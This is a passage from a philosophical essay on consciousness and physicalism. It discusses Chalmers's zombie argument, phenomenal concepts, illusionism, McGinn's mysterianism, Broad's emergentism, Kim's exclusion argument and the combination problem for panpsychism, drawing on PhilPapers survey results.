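Some functionalists think that being in pain is just being in a state that does what pain does. Your zombie twin is in such a state, so on this view it is in pain and isn't a zombie. These functionalists reject step 1, and they can object that it is merely a denial of their view.

Chalmers supports step 1 with the same argument as the objector who has accepted the wetness example. He says that physical facts concern only structure and function, and that no amount of structure and function guarantees experience. But these functionalists deny the second claim. *Conceivably possible zombies* observes that the appeal to what we can conceive gives them no new reason to change their minds.

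That doesn't mean the argument begs the question against everyone. A premise begs the question if nobody who doubts the conclusion has reason to accept it, but many physicalists accept step 1. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* give the answers of 1,785 philosophers who completed a survey in 2020. The percentages below combine those who accepted a view with those who leaned towards it. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and those not counted below gave other replies.

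| Question | Answers | Number answering |
|---|---|---|
| Zombies | Inconceivable 16%; conceivable but not metaphysically possible 37%; metaphysically possible 24% | 1,610 |
| Mind | Physicalism 52%; non-physicalism 32% | 1,733 |
| Consciousness | Functionalism 33%; dualism 22%; identity theory 13%; panpsychism 8%; eliminativism 5% | 1,020 |
| Is there a hard problem of consciousness? | Yes 62%; no 30% | 998 |

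The "hard problem" is Chalmers's name for the question of why brain processes come with experience at all. In 1996 he reported that respondents to informal surveys believed there was a further problem of this kind by two or three to one, and the 2020 figures are about two to one.

The most popular reply to the zombie argument accepts step 1 and rejects step 2. Its defenders often cite Kripke's own example of water. It seems conceivable that water isn't H₂O, but if water is H₂O, it is H₂O in every possible world where it exists. So conceivability doesn't always show that something is possible.

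Chalmers replies that when we try to conceive of water that isn't H₂O, we conceive of a possible world where some other clear liquid fills the lakes, and wrongly describe that liquid as water. If zombies worked the same way, there would be a possible world that seems to lack consciousness but has it. But consciousness can't be separated from how it seems, as Kripke said of pain. Chalmers allows that this argument could fail, but only if physical things have a hidden nature that physics doesn't describe.

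A physicalist can also turn the zombie argument around. It seems conceivable that people could be conscious in a world made only of physical things, arranged as they are here. If everything conceivable is possible, then physical things alone can be enough for consciousness. If they are enough in the metaphysical sense, they are enough in every possible world, so zombies are impossible. So either step 2 is false or one of the two worlds only seems conceivable. Chalmers could say that the purely physical world with conscious people only seems conceivable, since nobody can see how physical things alone would add up to an experience. The physicalist could answer that nobody understands consciousness well enough to be sure that zombies involve no hidden contradiction. Because there is this much doubt about what we can conceive, the zombie argument is a serious challenge to physicalism but not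 a proof that it is false.

### Pain as a brain process

Someone who didn't know that George Orwell was Eric Blair's pen name might wonder why the two men always turned up in the same places. Once they found out, they would have nothing left to explain. Some physicalists say the same about pain and a certain brain process. *Function and Phenomenology* points out that Chalmers asks why the brain's functions are "accompanied by" experience, which already treats the functions and the experience as two things. That objection to the wording is fair, but one can avoid it by asking why a certain brain process hurts.

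In *The Why of Consciousness* (1996), Hardcastle imagines a "water-mysterian" who accepts everything chemists say about how molecules make water wet, but still asks why water is H₂O. We can only answer that H₂O is what water is. Hardcastle thinks that people who ask why a certain brain process is conscious are in the same position. She doesn't want to call the connection a brute fact, because she agrees with Levine that such facts should be few and basic, and thinks it would be perverse to place one in the biology of the brain. She expects science to find an identity between consciousness and a brain process, and suggests that it may seem natural once we know more about the brain. But she admits that nothing she can say would persuade a sceptic, and calls the result a stand-off.

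However, someone who asks about pain can point to something that hasn't been explained, which is that it hurts. The water-mysterian has already heard an explanation of everything water does, so it is hard to see what else she wants explained.

Chalmers makes a related objection. If you knew the complete physical truth about the world, you could work out that H₂O fills the lakes and falls as rain, and so that water is H₂O, without being told this separately. But physicalists who find zombies conceivable have to accept that you couldn't work out in this way which brain process is pain. The identity between pain and a brain process would then be a basic principle, and the only other basic principles in science are fundamental laws. Chalmers thinks it would be more honest to call this one a law too, which would make pain and the brain process distinct.

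He also reports a reply by Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker, who say that you couldn't deduce truths about water from physics either, because nobody has a definition of "water" in the language of physics from which to start. Chalmers and Frank Jackson answer that you don't need a definition. You can usually tell from a full enough description whether something is a chair, though you would struggle to define "chair".

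In *The Material Mind* (English edition 2025), Kistler also denies that we could work out the properties of complex things just from physics and an analysis of our concepts. He argues that scientists have to discover by observation the laws that link a whole's properties to its parts and their structure. A ruby is red, for example, though none of the elements in it is. This makes consciousness look less exceptional. But a law that scientists first found by observation may still follow from the rest of physics. Kistler also says that more fundamental laws can explain these laws of composition, and nobody has explained in that way why a certain brain process hurts.

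If pain is a brain process, there is no further question about why the two go together. But we need a reason to believe that they are one thing. It isn't enough that they always occur together, since a dualist who posits a basic law linking them would expect that too. A physicalist can say that one thing is simpler than two joined by a law. She can also say that pain makes you pull your hand away, and that the brain process seems able to do this on its own. These are good reasons to take the identity seriously, but they don't make it clearer why the process hurts or which process it is.

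### Two ways of thinking about one thing

Many physicalists now concede that pain isn't like water or heat in this respect. They think the difference comes from how we think about our own experiences. *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap* (Chalmers, 2006) describes several versions of this idea and criticises all of them.

Brian Loar held that our concepts of our own experiences are recognitional, like the concept you might have of a kind of cactus that you can recognise on sight without knowing any botany. If you then learned the plant's scientific description, you couldn't tell just by thinking that it described the cactus you recognise. On Loar's view, though, you recognise pain by the pain itself, whereas you recognise the cactus by how it looks. David Papineau suggested that a concept of an experience contains the experience, much as a sentence can contain a word that it quotes.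 Other philosophers compare these concepts with "now", because you can't work out what time it is now from even a complete timetable of the day's events.

If any of these accounts is right, you could never get from a complete description of the neurons to the thought "it feels like *this*" by reasoning alone, even if the description and the thought were about the same thing.

In Jackson's thought experiment, Mary is a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she comes out and sees something red, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. If she does learn something new, the physical facts she knew were apparently not all the facts. A physicalist can reply that Mary has gained a new way of thinking about a fact she already knew.

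Chalmers argues that physicalists can't explain the gap by appealing to a feature of our concepts. For any such feature, he asks whether we can conceive of physical duplicates of ourselves who lack it.

- If we can, then the physical facts don't explain why we have the feature, and there is a new gap between the brain and our concepts.
- If we can't, then zombies would have the feature too. But a zombie Mary who left the room would learn only how to do things such as sort red objects from green ones. There would be nothing it was like for her to see red, so she couldn't find out what it was like. The feature therefore can't explain what the real Mary learns.

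Katalin Balog responds to the second half of this dilemma by arguing that a zombie who says "I am conscious" is saying something true, because it uses "conscious" to refer to one of its brain states. Chalmers finds this implausible. He imagines two zombies arguing about whether they are conscious in any sense beyond what their brains do, and thinks the one who says no would clearly be right.

A better physicalist reply is to explain why people report an explanatory gap. A zombie has the same brain as its conscious twin, so it says the same things, including that there is a gap. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers doesn't dispute that behaviour can be explained in physical terms. If it can, then there is a physical explanation of why people say that experience is hard to explain, and it holds whether or not physicalism is true. An account of our concepts might provide that explanation.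 We would then expect people to report a gap even if nothing were missing, so these reports would be weaker evidence against physicalism.

This wouldn't tell us why pain hurts, and Chalmers would say that he believes in his experiences because he has them, not because he hears himself talking about them. But he grants that a physical explanation of the gap would count considerably in favour of physicalism. The dilemma's second half also depends on what we want to explain. If knowing what Mary knows requires having had an experience, then no feature she shares with a zombie could explain her knowledge. But a shared feature might explain why she and everyone else find the connection puzzling.

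This approach treats first-person and third-person descriptions as different ways of thinking about the same facts. DeBrota and List (2026), in *Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism*, question that. Their example is the thought "I am seeing a beige computer screen", which Christian List has as he writes. The orthodox view is that this expresses the same fact as "Christian is seeing a beige computer screen". DeBrota and List take seriously the idea that it expresses a different fact, which holds only from List's point of view. They note that nearly everyone in the debate, from physicalists to dualists like Chalmers, assumes that reality is a single objective world with no such facts.

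If there are such facts, Mary may have learned one of them. A physicalist would then have to show that the physical facts guarantee them too. DeBrota and List argue that such facts would also conflict with a set of assumptions that most scientists make, including that there is only one world.

### Gaps everywhere

Schaffer (2017), in *The Ground Between the Gaps*, argues that explanatory gaps are not unique to consciousness. He holds that there is one even between a water molecule and the suitably bonded hydrogen and oxygen atoms that make it up.

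His argument relies on a debate about when things make up a further thing. Universalists say that any things do, so your left shoe and the Moon together make up an object. Nihilists say that no things ever do, so there are atoms arranged like a table but no table. In the PhilPapers survey, only 8% of the 574 philosophers who answered a question about nihilism accepted it or leaned towards it. But Schaffer's argument requires only that nihilism is consistent. If it is, you can't rule it out by reasoning alone, so you can't get from the three atoms to a molecule that way. You also need a principle that says when things make up a whole, and another about what the whole is like.

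Schaffer thinks that all explanations have this structure. It takes a law of nature to connect a rock to a broken window. It takes what he calls a principle of grounding, a principle about how less basic things depend on more basic ones, to connect three atoms to a molecule. He thinks a principle of this kind also connects a brain state to a feeling. In his view, zombies involve no logical contradiction but are metaphysically impossible, because the principles of grounding rule them out. On this view, the same is true of a case in which the atoms of a water molecule exist but the molecule doesn't.

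*Grounding the Gaps or Bumping the Rug?* (2019) argues that even if we accept Schaffer's picture, a gap remains for consciousness, and that it causes most of the same trouble. Suppose the nihilist is right and there are no water molecules, only atoms arranged as water molecules. The atoms still attract and slide past one another, and together they still spread across the glass. We can explain all of this without deciding whether the atoms make up anything. The missing principle therefore makes no difference to anything we wanted to know about water, whereas the principle linking the brain to pain would have to settle whether anything hurts at all.

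A single rule about composition could also cover molecules, tables and planets. For experience, we would seem to need principles that match particular brain states with particular feelings, such as one state with pain and another with the taste of coffee. Schaffer accepts that brain and mind aren't related as part to whole, the way atoms and molecules are. He says that the two cases need different principles but that neither is more transparent than the other.

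It is also hard to tell one of Schaffer's principles from the dualist's basic law. Both say that a certain brain state comes with a certain feeling, and neither follows from physics by reasoning alone. Schaffer would say that his principle holds in every possible world, while the dualist's law holds only in some. This difference matters because it separates metaphysical from lawful sufficiency. The example of the water molecule shows that physicalists can accept a principle of this kind without treating consciousness as the sole exception, but it doesn't show that the link between brain and feeling holds in every possible world.

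### Illusionism

All these physicalists accept that experience is real and try to explain how it could be physical. Illusionists say we are wrong about what needs explaining. When a magician appears to saw someone in half, you have to explain why the audience thinks it has happened, not how a person could survive it. Keith Frankish, a leading defender of illusionism, similarly thinks we should explain why people believe they have experiences with a private, indescribable quality that no physical account could capture.

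An illusionist can argue like this:

1. Processes in the brain cause our beliefs about experience, including the belief that it is more than anything the brain does.
2. We can explain how those processes cause the beliefs without supposing that the beliefs are true.
3. So the beliefs give us no good reason to think that experience has any such extra quality.

We don't yet have the explanation proposed in step 2, but it should be easier to find than an explanation of experience itself, because it seems we can define beliefs by what they do.

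Chalmers considers this one of the most interesting arguments for physicalism. His main objection is that our belief in experience doesn't rest only on what people say about it. Explaining other people's reports might remove your reason to think they have experiences, but you would still have your reason to think you do, which is that you are having one now. In his 1996 book, he says he has little idea what it could mean to call consciousness an illusion.

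Strawson (2021), in *Oh you materialist!*, is much harsher, calling the denial of experience the silliest view anyone has ever held, or equal silliest. He is a materialist himself, but he insists materialism has always been the claim that experience is wholly physical, never that it doesn't exist. If experience didn't exist, he says, nobody would ever have suffered. Some illusionists answer that suffering consists in having certain beliefs. Strawson replies that they must then hold there is nothing unpleasant about having those beliefs, even for someone being burned alive.

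He admits in a footnote that he is begging the question, but says you can't avoid it when someone denies what is certain, just as you can't when arguing with a person who thinks that two and two make five. That is reasonable if illusionists really deny that pain hurts, but most don't put it that way. They say that people are in pain in the ordinary sense, because they are in a state that takes over their attention and that they desperately want to end. They deny that the hurting is anything more than this.

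A stubbed toe certainly hurts, but we can be less certain that the hurting couldn't consist in anything the brain does. That is a theory about pain, and you can't confirm it just by being in pain. An illusionist who denies only the theory has a defensible position, although it is close to ordinary functionalism, and she still has to make it believable that hurting could be nothing more than a state's control over your attention and behaviour. An illusionist who denies that anything is felt at all has to persuade us to give up something we are more certain of than any premise she could use.

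### An explanation that human minds can't grasp

McGinn thought Searle had no real theory of consciousness, but he doesn't have one either, and he thinks he can explain why. In a 1989 paper, he argued that some natural property of the brain fully explains consciousness but that humans will never understand what it is. Monkeys can't understand electrons, even though electrons aren't supernatural. Our minds, like theirs, evolved for particular tasks, so we should expect them to have limits.

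McGinn argues that we can't reach the property by any of the routes open to us:

1. Looking inwards tells us about our experiences, but nothing about how they depend on the brain.
2. Looking at the brain, with or without instruments, shows us only things in space, such as cells and the currents in them. None of them explains an experience.
3. When scientists go beyond what they observe, they introduce only what they need to explain the observations, and they model it on things they have already observed. So starting from the brain as we observe it, they will only ever arrive at more things of the same sort.

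The last step of McGinn's argument is the weakest. Physicists have used mathematics to arrive at ideas that are nothing like anything we see, such as curved spacetime and the quantum states of particles. It is hard to say in advance how far mathematics could take them. The comparison with monkeys is also imperfect. Monkeys don't wonder what electrons are, whereas we can at least ask how the brain produces experience and say what is wrong with most of the answers. This doesn't show that we will find the explanation, but it weakens McGinn's claim that we can't.

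Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2011) call this kind of view "a priori mysterianism". On this view, a perfect reasoner could work out the facts about experience from the physical facts, although we can't, and would see that zombies involve a contradiction. Chalmers's point about structure and function makes this difficult to accept. If the property McGinn has in mind is a matter of structure and function, we already know how to study that sort of thing, and a physicalist has to explain why more of it would help. If it is something else, it may not be physical in any sense that physicists would recognise.

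McGinn could reply that we shouldn't expect to be able to say which it is, and his view is consistent. He is also right that our failure to explain something doesn't show that it has no explanation. But he thinks an explanation exists mainly because brains plainly produce consciousness and can't do it by a miracle. A dualist who believes in a basic law agrees with both claims, but thinks we can't derive consciousness from physics because it doesn't follow from physics.

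## If the wetness model fails: new basic laws, or experience in the parts

Suppose experience isn't something neurons do together in the way that wetness is something molecules do together. You could still believe that brains have experiences without the help of souls. One option is strong emergence, the view that suitably organised neurons produce experience under a basic law that isn't part of current physics. The other is panpsychism, the view that the particles in the neurons already have some simple form of experience.

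### How causes combine

In *Of the Composition of Causes*, a chapter of *A System of Logic*, Mill describes a body that one force pushes north while another pushes it east. It ends up as far north and as far east as the two forces would have taken it separately. Mill calls it the "composition of causes" when a joint effect is the sum of the separate effects. He thought chemistry was different. Hydrogen burns and oxygen helps other things burn, but the two combine to make water, which puts fires out. Symons (2018) says in *Brute Facts about Emergence* that several British philosophers of the 1920s echoed Mill's view that chemistry has its own laws.

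One of them, C. D. Broad (1925), points out in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives* that to predict what a whole will do, you need to know both what its parts do separately and a law for combining them. Suppose one tap puts ten litres a minute into a tank and another puts in five. Together they won't necessarily put in fifteen. If they draw on the same pipe, each may run more slowly when the other is open. If one runs hot and the other cold, the water may change volume as it mixes. We feel sure of predictions like this because we have watched similar things combine before.

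Broad distinguishes cases by how widely the combining law applies. The springs and wheels of a clock obey the same laws as springs and wheels anywhere else. Chemists in 1925 had no such general laws for silver chloride. Even if they had studied silver, chlorine and all the other compounds of each, they would still have had to examine silver chloride to learn its properties. As far as anyone knew, the law that gave it those properties applied only to that substance. Broad called such laws "trans-ordinal" because they connect one level, or order, with the next.

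Broad didn't think that silver and chlorine needed an extra ingredient to make silver chloride. Whenever the two combine in the right proportions and structure, you get its properties, and you never get them otherwise. He used the same idea to argue against biologists who explained life by an "entelechy", a special ingredient found only in living things. Nobody has ever isolated an entelechy, or revived a corpse by moving one into it from a living man. Broad suspected that people believed in entelechies because they thought the only alternative was to treat organisms as machines. People who argue for the soul can overlook a third possibility in the same way. Even if nothing we know about neurons explains experience, experience might depend on a law about organised neurons and not on an extra ingredient.

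### The archangel and the smell of ammonia

Broad imagined a "mathematical archangel" who could do any calculation and see the structure of atoms. If all of chemistry follows from general laws about particles, the archangel could work out, without ever coming across ammonia, that its molecules contain three hydrogen atoms and one nitrogen atom and that it dissolves readily in water. He could also predict what it would do to the lining of a human nose and the nerves behind it. But Broad says the archangel couldn't predict that anyone would smell anything, let alone the particular smell of ammonia, unless somebody told him or he had smelled it himself.

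Broad's example came more than fifty years before Jackson's story of Mary, and he uses it to make two claims. The first is that the archangel couldn't know *what* ammonia smells like. Physicalists who say that Mary only gains a new way of thinking about a fact she already knew can say the same about the archangel. Broad gives them some support by saying that nobody could form the idea of sky-blue just by thinking about colour in general, whereas we can easily describe something moving at a speed and in a direction that we have never seen.

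The other claim is that the archangel couldn't know there would be a smell *at all*. This is harder to explain by a missing concept. If he had experiences, he would know what an experience is, and he could ask whether a man with ammonia in his nose was having one. Broad thinks he would find no answer in the physics. A functionalist would reply that smelling something just is detecting it and reacting in certain ways, so the archangel had already predicted the experience.

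In *Varieties of Emergence*, Chalmers (2002) says he thinks consciousness is the only clear case of strong emergence. He counts a phenomenon as strongly emergent if no one could deduce truths about it, even in principle, from truths about the lower level, a test he used again in a 2006 paper. He contrasts this with the Game of Life, in which the squares of a grid turn on and off according to a few simple rules. Small patterns called gliders travel across the grid, which you might not have expected, but anyone with enough patience can derive them from the rules.

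If experience depends on basic laws of its own, it might need many of them. Broad thought we would need at least one for each basic kind of sensory quality, such as colour, smell and temperature. He also thought that even if we knew that colours go with vibrations, we couldn't work out which vibration goes with sky-blue. Unlike the laws of physics, which are few and apply everywhere, these laws would be numerous and, as far as we know, would apply only to things with nervous systems. A believer in strong emergence can hope that a few general principles cover all the cases, but if Broad is right about sky-blue, we couldn't work out the details from them.

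### What quantum mechanics explained

Erwin Schrödinger published the central equation of quantum mechanics in 1926, a year after Broad's book. Physicists were soon using it to explain how electrons hold atoms together, so chemistry stopped looking like a good example of emergence. The philosopher Brian McLaughlin argued in 1992 that the British emergentists lost their following for this reason, and that they hadn't made any philosophical mistake. Hilbert and Sartenaer (2025), in *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism*, present evidence against this history and think philosophical criticism played a larger part in the decline.

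Some philosophers of chemistry think that the emergentists gave up too soon. Ethanol, the alcohol in wine, and dimethyl ether, a gas, are both made of two carbon atoms, six hydrogen and one oxygen, but arranged differently. To apply Schrödinger's equation, you start from the Hamiltonian, an expression for the energy of all the electrons and nuclei. Scerri (2024) points out in *A Commentary on Robin Hendry's Views on Molecular Structure* that two such compounds have the same Hamiltonian. So you can't tell from the equation alone which of them you have, and Symons reports that Robin Hendry and others conclude that chemistry doesn't reduce to quantum mechanics.

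This doesn't make ethanol strongly emergent in the sense used here, because the definition lets you start from the parts *and* their arrangement. Once you say where the nuclei are, you can calculate how the electrons spread out around them and how the molecule will behave. Chalmers similarly argues that even if the laws of chemistry didn't follow from the laws of physics, someone who knew where every atom was at every moment could tell which molecules there were.

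We can infer less about experience from Broad's mistake about chemistry than it may seem, because he was much more cautious about chemistry than about smell. He said only that nobody knew of a general law from which the properties of silver chloride followed, and he allowed that there might be one. But he called the laws linking particles to smells "certainly of the emergent type". In his ammonia example, he also assumed that chemistry *did* follow from the laws of particles. Quantum mechanics therefore put us roughly in the position he imagined for the archangel, and nobody has yet deduced from the chemistry of ammonia and the physiology of the nose that there is a smell.

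### Whether emergence can be brute

Strawson thinks that strong emergence makes no sense. He argues that if Y emerges from X, Y must depend on X alone, because otherwise some of Y would come from somewhere else. So something about X alone must be sufficient for Y. He calls emergence "brute" if nothing about X accounts for Y, and says it would be a miracle every time it happened. It would be unintelligible "even to God", and not just to human beings, because there would be nothing to understand.

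He adds that if emergence can be brute, then anything can come from anything. Dross could turn into gold, and concrete things could come from abstract ones. He isn't even sure we could rule out getting a negative number by adding certain positive ones.

That doesn't follow, because a basic law still restricts what can happen. If it is a law that brains in a certain state are in pain, then such brains are always in pain and don't turn into gold instead. The strength of gravity may be a brute fact too, but we don't expect it to change overnight. Strawson considers whether brute emergence could be perfectly regular, and replies that a regular miracle is a contradiction, since a miracle violates a law of nature. But brute emergence that follows its own law doesn't violate that law, so to be a miracle it would have to violate another one, such as a law of physics.

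Strawson's point about "X alone" is better. An emergentist (someone who believes in strong emergence) explains pain by neurons together with a further law. This makes the neurons lawfully sufficient for pain, but Strawson requires them to be metaphysically sufficient. He thinks this requirement is part of what "emerge" means, and says that anyone who uses the word differently has joined "the Humpty Dumpty army". But the emergentist could choose another word, and the meaning of "emerge" can't settle whether basic laws link brains to experiences.

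She could also try to meet his requirement by saying that neurons by nature have the power to produce experience when arranged in the right way. Broad saw that, instead of adding a law for silver chloride, one could similarly say that silver has a "latent" property that appears only in the presence of chlorine. He thought it mattered little which one said.

It matters for the definition of emergence, though. *Collapsing Strong Emergence's Collapse Problem* (Fritzman, 2024) explains the difficulty, which the philosopher Elanor Taylor calls the collapse problem. Suppose a whole gets a new property when its parts stand in a certain relation. Then each part already had the ability to combine with the others to produce that property. Anyone who knew everything about the parts would know about this ability and could deduce the new property, so it wouldn't count as emergent.

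An emergentist can avoid this by excluding powers that the parts show only in that one kind of whole. Strawson has to exclude them too. Otherwise neurons could meet his requirement simply by having the power to produce experience, just as every cause satisfies the containment principle if "containing" an effect includes being able to produce it. He in effect excludes them when he rejects particles that are merely suited to making up experience. But then he needs to explain why a power to produce experience couldn't be a basic feature of matter, and he offers little beyond his conviction that it couldn't.

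### Unexplained laws

One objection to strong emergence is that it leaves something unexplained, which violates the principle of sufficient reason, the claim that everything has an explanation. But Symons notes that few philosophers now accept the principle in this strong form, largely because of an argument by Peter van Inwagen. He asks what explains all the truths that could have been false, taken together. If the explanation is one of those truths, it has to help explain itself. If it is a truth that couldn't have been false, and it guarantees what it explains, then the truths it explains couldn't have been false either. So if nothing explains itself, the principle implies that everything that happens had to happen.

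Symons recommends keeping the principle as a rule of method. Under this rule, if someone tells you that a plane vanished for no reason, you keep looking, because people who keep looking usually find a reason. You can follow this advice and still accept that some facts have no explanation, but it is hard to know when you have reached one. Physicists have proved that explanations of a certain kind are impossible for entangled particles. Nobody has a comparable proof about brains and experience, and the zombie argument relies on disputed claims about what we can conceive.

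Samuel Alexander, another emergentist of the 1920s, said we should accept emergent qualities, including chemical ones, with "natural piety" rather than try to explain them. A physicist who followed his advice in 1920 might not have looked for the quantum explanation of chemical bonds.

Strawson accepts some unexplained facts, such as a basic particle having its basic properties for no further reason. Physicalists also accept unexplained facts, as long as they belong to physics. So the disagreement is about where such facts can occur. An emergentist puts one at the level of the brain, which Levine thought would be odd. The law of gravity involves only masses and distances, while a basic law of pain might have to involve a complicated pattern of activity in millions of cells. That complexity makes the law less likely to be true, but not impossible.

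### What an emergent mind could do

You touch a hot stove and pull your hand away. Most people would say that the pain made you do it. Jaegwon Kim, whose account of functional reduction fits wetness so well, argued that an emergentist can't easily say this. His exclusion argument goes roughly like this:

1. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
2. The movement of your hand has a cause, so it has a sufficient physical cause, such as the firing of certain neurons.
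3. Your pain is distinct from the firing of those neurons and from every other physical event.
4. An event doesn't have two separate sufficient causes, except in special cases, such as when two bullets hit a man's heart at the same moment.
5. Pulling your hand off a stove isn't a special case of that kind.
6. So your pain didn't cause your hand to move.

The problem remains even if the pain causes only other mental states, such as a wish for cold water. If that wish also depends on neurons under a basic law, the neurons are enough to produce it, so the pain plays no part in causing it.

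An emergentist who wants to hold that pain can move your hand can reject step 1 and say that a conscious whole changes what its parts do. Philosophers call this downward causation. Symons describes a 1999 argument of Kim's that the idea is circular, because a whole that acts on its own parts acts on what makes it what it is, and so causes itself. But there is no circle if the whole at one moment affects its parts a moment later.

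The more serious problem is that physicists already have a theory of the particles in your brain, quantum field theory. It makes definite predictions about how any arrangement of those particles will develop, though some are only about probabilities. If an emergent mind moved your hand, some of these predictions would presumably be wrong. They could be, since nobody has checked the particles of a working brain one by one. But the theory has passed very precise tests elsewhere, and nobody has a good alternative that makes an exception for brains.

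Chalmers knows of no compelling evidence for downward causation, but thinks quantum mechanics is the most likely place to find it. On some interpretations, a quantum system changes smoothly until someone measures it, and then jumps into a definite state. Nobody knows exactly what counts as a measurement, and a few people have suggested that consciousness causes the jump. Consciousness would then have a physical effect, but if the result of the jump is still random, pain would not determine whether you pull your hand away from the stove.

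The emergentist can instead accept the conclusion and say that experience has no effects. This view, epiphenomenalism, is one of the two possibilities that Suri and McClelland find equally attractive. Quantum field theory is then no objection, because the new law adds experiences without moving any particles. But if epiphenomenalism is true, nobody has ever cried out because of a pain, or written about consciousness because they were conscious. It is also puzzling that burns hurt and food tastes good, since natural selection can't favour a feeling that doesn't affect what an animal does.

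She can also reject step 4. A law ties pain to the firing of neurons, so they don't occur together by coincidence, as two bullets might. Perhaps, then, both can be sufficient causes of the movement. But if the firing is sufficient by itself, it is hard to see what the pain adds.

An identity theorist has the simplest answer. She rejects step 3 because she thinks the pain *is* the firing of the neurons, so the pain moves your hand if the firing does. The exclusion argument is therefore a good reason to prefer physicalism to strong emergence.

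### From no emergence to panpsychism

Nagel requires the properties of a whole to follow from its parts, which rules out strong emergence. He also thinks the physical properties of a brain's parts can't account for experience. In *The Real Combination Problem*, the philosopher Sam Coleman explains how these two views lead to panpsychism once Nagel adds that you could build a conscious being out of ordinary matter. The matter must then have mental properties of some kind.

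Strawson reaches much the same conclusion from the claims that experience is real and that everything real is physical. He says that matter arranged as it is in a brain constitutes experience "all by itself". If emergence can't be brute, that matter can't have been wholly without experience before it was arranged that way. At first he concludes only that some basic constituents of matter involve experience. He then bets that they all do, because he would be surprised if nature's basic constituents were of two such different kinds. It doesn't follow that a stone has experiences, and he doesn't believe that it does. Its constituents might have experiences without the stone having any, just as each person in a crowd might feel something without the crowd itself feeling anything.

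Strawson accepts that experience is "really just neurons firing", though he thinks there is much more to neurons than physicists and neuroscientists can record. So he agrees that physical processes are sufficient for consciousness, but he counts experience among the basic features of the physical.

You can accept that experience doesn't come from things that have none without being a panpsychist. Clarke concluded that we have immaterial souls, Cudworth and Locke concluded that a mind came first, and Bekkers and Ciaunica are idealists. Panpsychists therefore need a further reason to place the original experience in particles rather than in a soul or a god.

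Strawson takes part of that reason from the astronomer Arthur Eddington, who pointed out in 1928 that physicists know about atoms only through instrument readings. The readings show how an atom affects other things, not what it is like in itself. But Eddington knew what lay behind the readings in one case, his own brain, where he found consciousness. He thought it "rather silly" to assume that matter in general has a nature inconsistent with thought and then to wonder where thought comes from.

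Strawson is right that physics leaves room for experience in matter, but that isn't evidence that there is any. A brain is also an odd sample to generalise from, because it is among the most elaborately organised things we know of, and an electron in a rock may have little in common with it. Strawson says there is no evidence for matter without experience, but there is no evidence that electrons feel anything either. He admits that his proposal can't be tested scientifically, so most of its support has to come from his claim that brute emergence is impossible.

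In 1890, the American psychologist William James explained the appeal of that claim in a passage that Strawson quotes. A girl in a novel excuses her illegitimate baby by saying that it was a very small one. James thought that people who say consciousness began as a faint glimmer make the same excuse, because even the faintest consciousness is "an illegitimate birth in any philosophy that starts without it". This is a fair criticism of anyone who thinks that gradual emergence removes the difficulty, but it doesn't show that consciousness never emerged from things that lacked it.

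Panpsychists may also have an answer to the exclusion argument. If experience is what matter is like in itself, then it is part of what exerts the forces physicists measure, rather than a second cause alongside the physical one. But this gives a causal role to the experiences of particles, and doesn't show that a person's experience, such as the pain in your hand, has one too.

### The combination problem

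James also stated what became the main objection to panpsychism, in a passage that *Experiences Don't Sum* (Goff 2006) quotes. He imagines a hundred feelings, shuffled and packed together as closely as possible. Each is still the feeling it always was and includes no awareness of the others. If a feeling belonging to the whole group also appeared, James argues, this "101st feeling" would be a totally new fact. "A curious physical law" might make the hundred feelings a signal for its creation, but no one could ever deduce the new feeling from them.

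Goff turns this against Strawson. Even if each of the billion particles in your brain feels slightly pained, it seems that all those little pains could exist, in exactly that arrangement, without there also being a person who feels anything. This is the zombie argument again, with experience added to the particles. So panpsychists, who adopted their view to avoid brute emergence, seem to need it too.

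Strawson anticipated the problem. He says that our experience could differ from a particle's as much as a brain differs from an electron, but we would still be explaining experience in terms of experience, just as we explain liquidity in terms of other physical properties. Goff answers that it isn't enough for both to be experience. We can understand how molecules that slide past one another make up a liquid, but nobody can say how two subjects of experience would make up a third.

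Goff argues that Strawson can't defend his view by saying that our experience consists of billions of tiny ones and we just can't tell. Strawson's argument against ordinary physicalists assumes that we know what an experience is in itself simply by having it. That is supposed to be how we know that pain isn't just structure and behaviour. But if you can have an experience without noticing that it consists of billions of others, you might also have one without noticing that it consists entirely of what neurons do. Strawson could say that we know only part of the nature of our experiences, but he would then have to show that the part we know rules out ordinary physicalism without ruling out his own view.

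Goff also tries to show that experiences can't add up at all. If ten slight pains together made up one severe pain, then what it is like to have each slight pain would have to be part of what it is like to have the severe one. But someone in severe pain doesn't feel slightly pained, so the slight pains aren't parts of the severe one.

This is less convincing. A ten-kilogram rock can have one-kilogram parts without weighing one kilogram. Goff would say experiences are different, because there is nothing more to an experience than how it feels. Yet when you hear three notes as a chord, each note seems to contribute to how the chord sounds, even if you can't pick it out. But the chord involves only one listener. James's problem was about feelings that belong to different subjects, and it remains even if one subject's feelings can blend.

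Coleman thinks the trouble comes from supposing that particles are subjects. In *The Real Combination Problem*, he describes someone who is cold, tired and smelling roast beef, all at once and from a single point of view. He argues that no collection of smaller subjects could combine into a subject like her. He concludes that panpsychists must either stop trying to explain our experience by the experience of particles or stop saying that particles are subjects. He recommends the second. On his view, particles have qualities of the sort we find in experience, but no subject is there to experience them. He regards this as a form of neutral monism, the view that the basic stuff of the world is neither mental nor physical in the usual sense.

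It is hard to say what an unfelt quality of coldness would be. Coleman's particles aren't conscious, so he has to explain how things that aren't subjects make up a subject. Strawson, who thinks there can be no experience without someone to have it, could object that panpsychism was meant to avoid this kind of leap. Coleman could try to explain a subject by what a brain does with the qualities, such as combining and responding to them. But a functionalist would then ask why the brain needs the unfelt qualities at all.

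Panpsychists could instead accept James's "curious physical law" and treat it as a basic fact that certain arrangements of tiny experiences produce a larger one. They would then have no principled objection to strong emergence. According to *The Real Combination Problem*, James Van Cleve argued in 1990 that Nagel's argument is a better case for emergence than for panpsychism. An emergentist also needs a basic law, but she doesn't have to believe that electrons feel anything. A panpsychist can reply that it is easier to get experience from smaller experiences than from neurons, but nobody knows how either would work, so we have no way of comparing them.

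## What brain evidence shows about necessary and sufficient conditions

Emergentists, panpsychists and physicalists disagree about why a working brain has experiences, but they agree that it has them. Someone who thinks physical processes are sufficient for consciousness could therefore leave the "why" aside and argue from what we observe:

1. Whenever a brain is in certain states, there is experience.
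2. Those states are physical.
3. So something physical is sufficient for experience.

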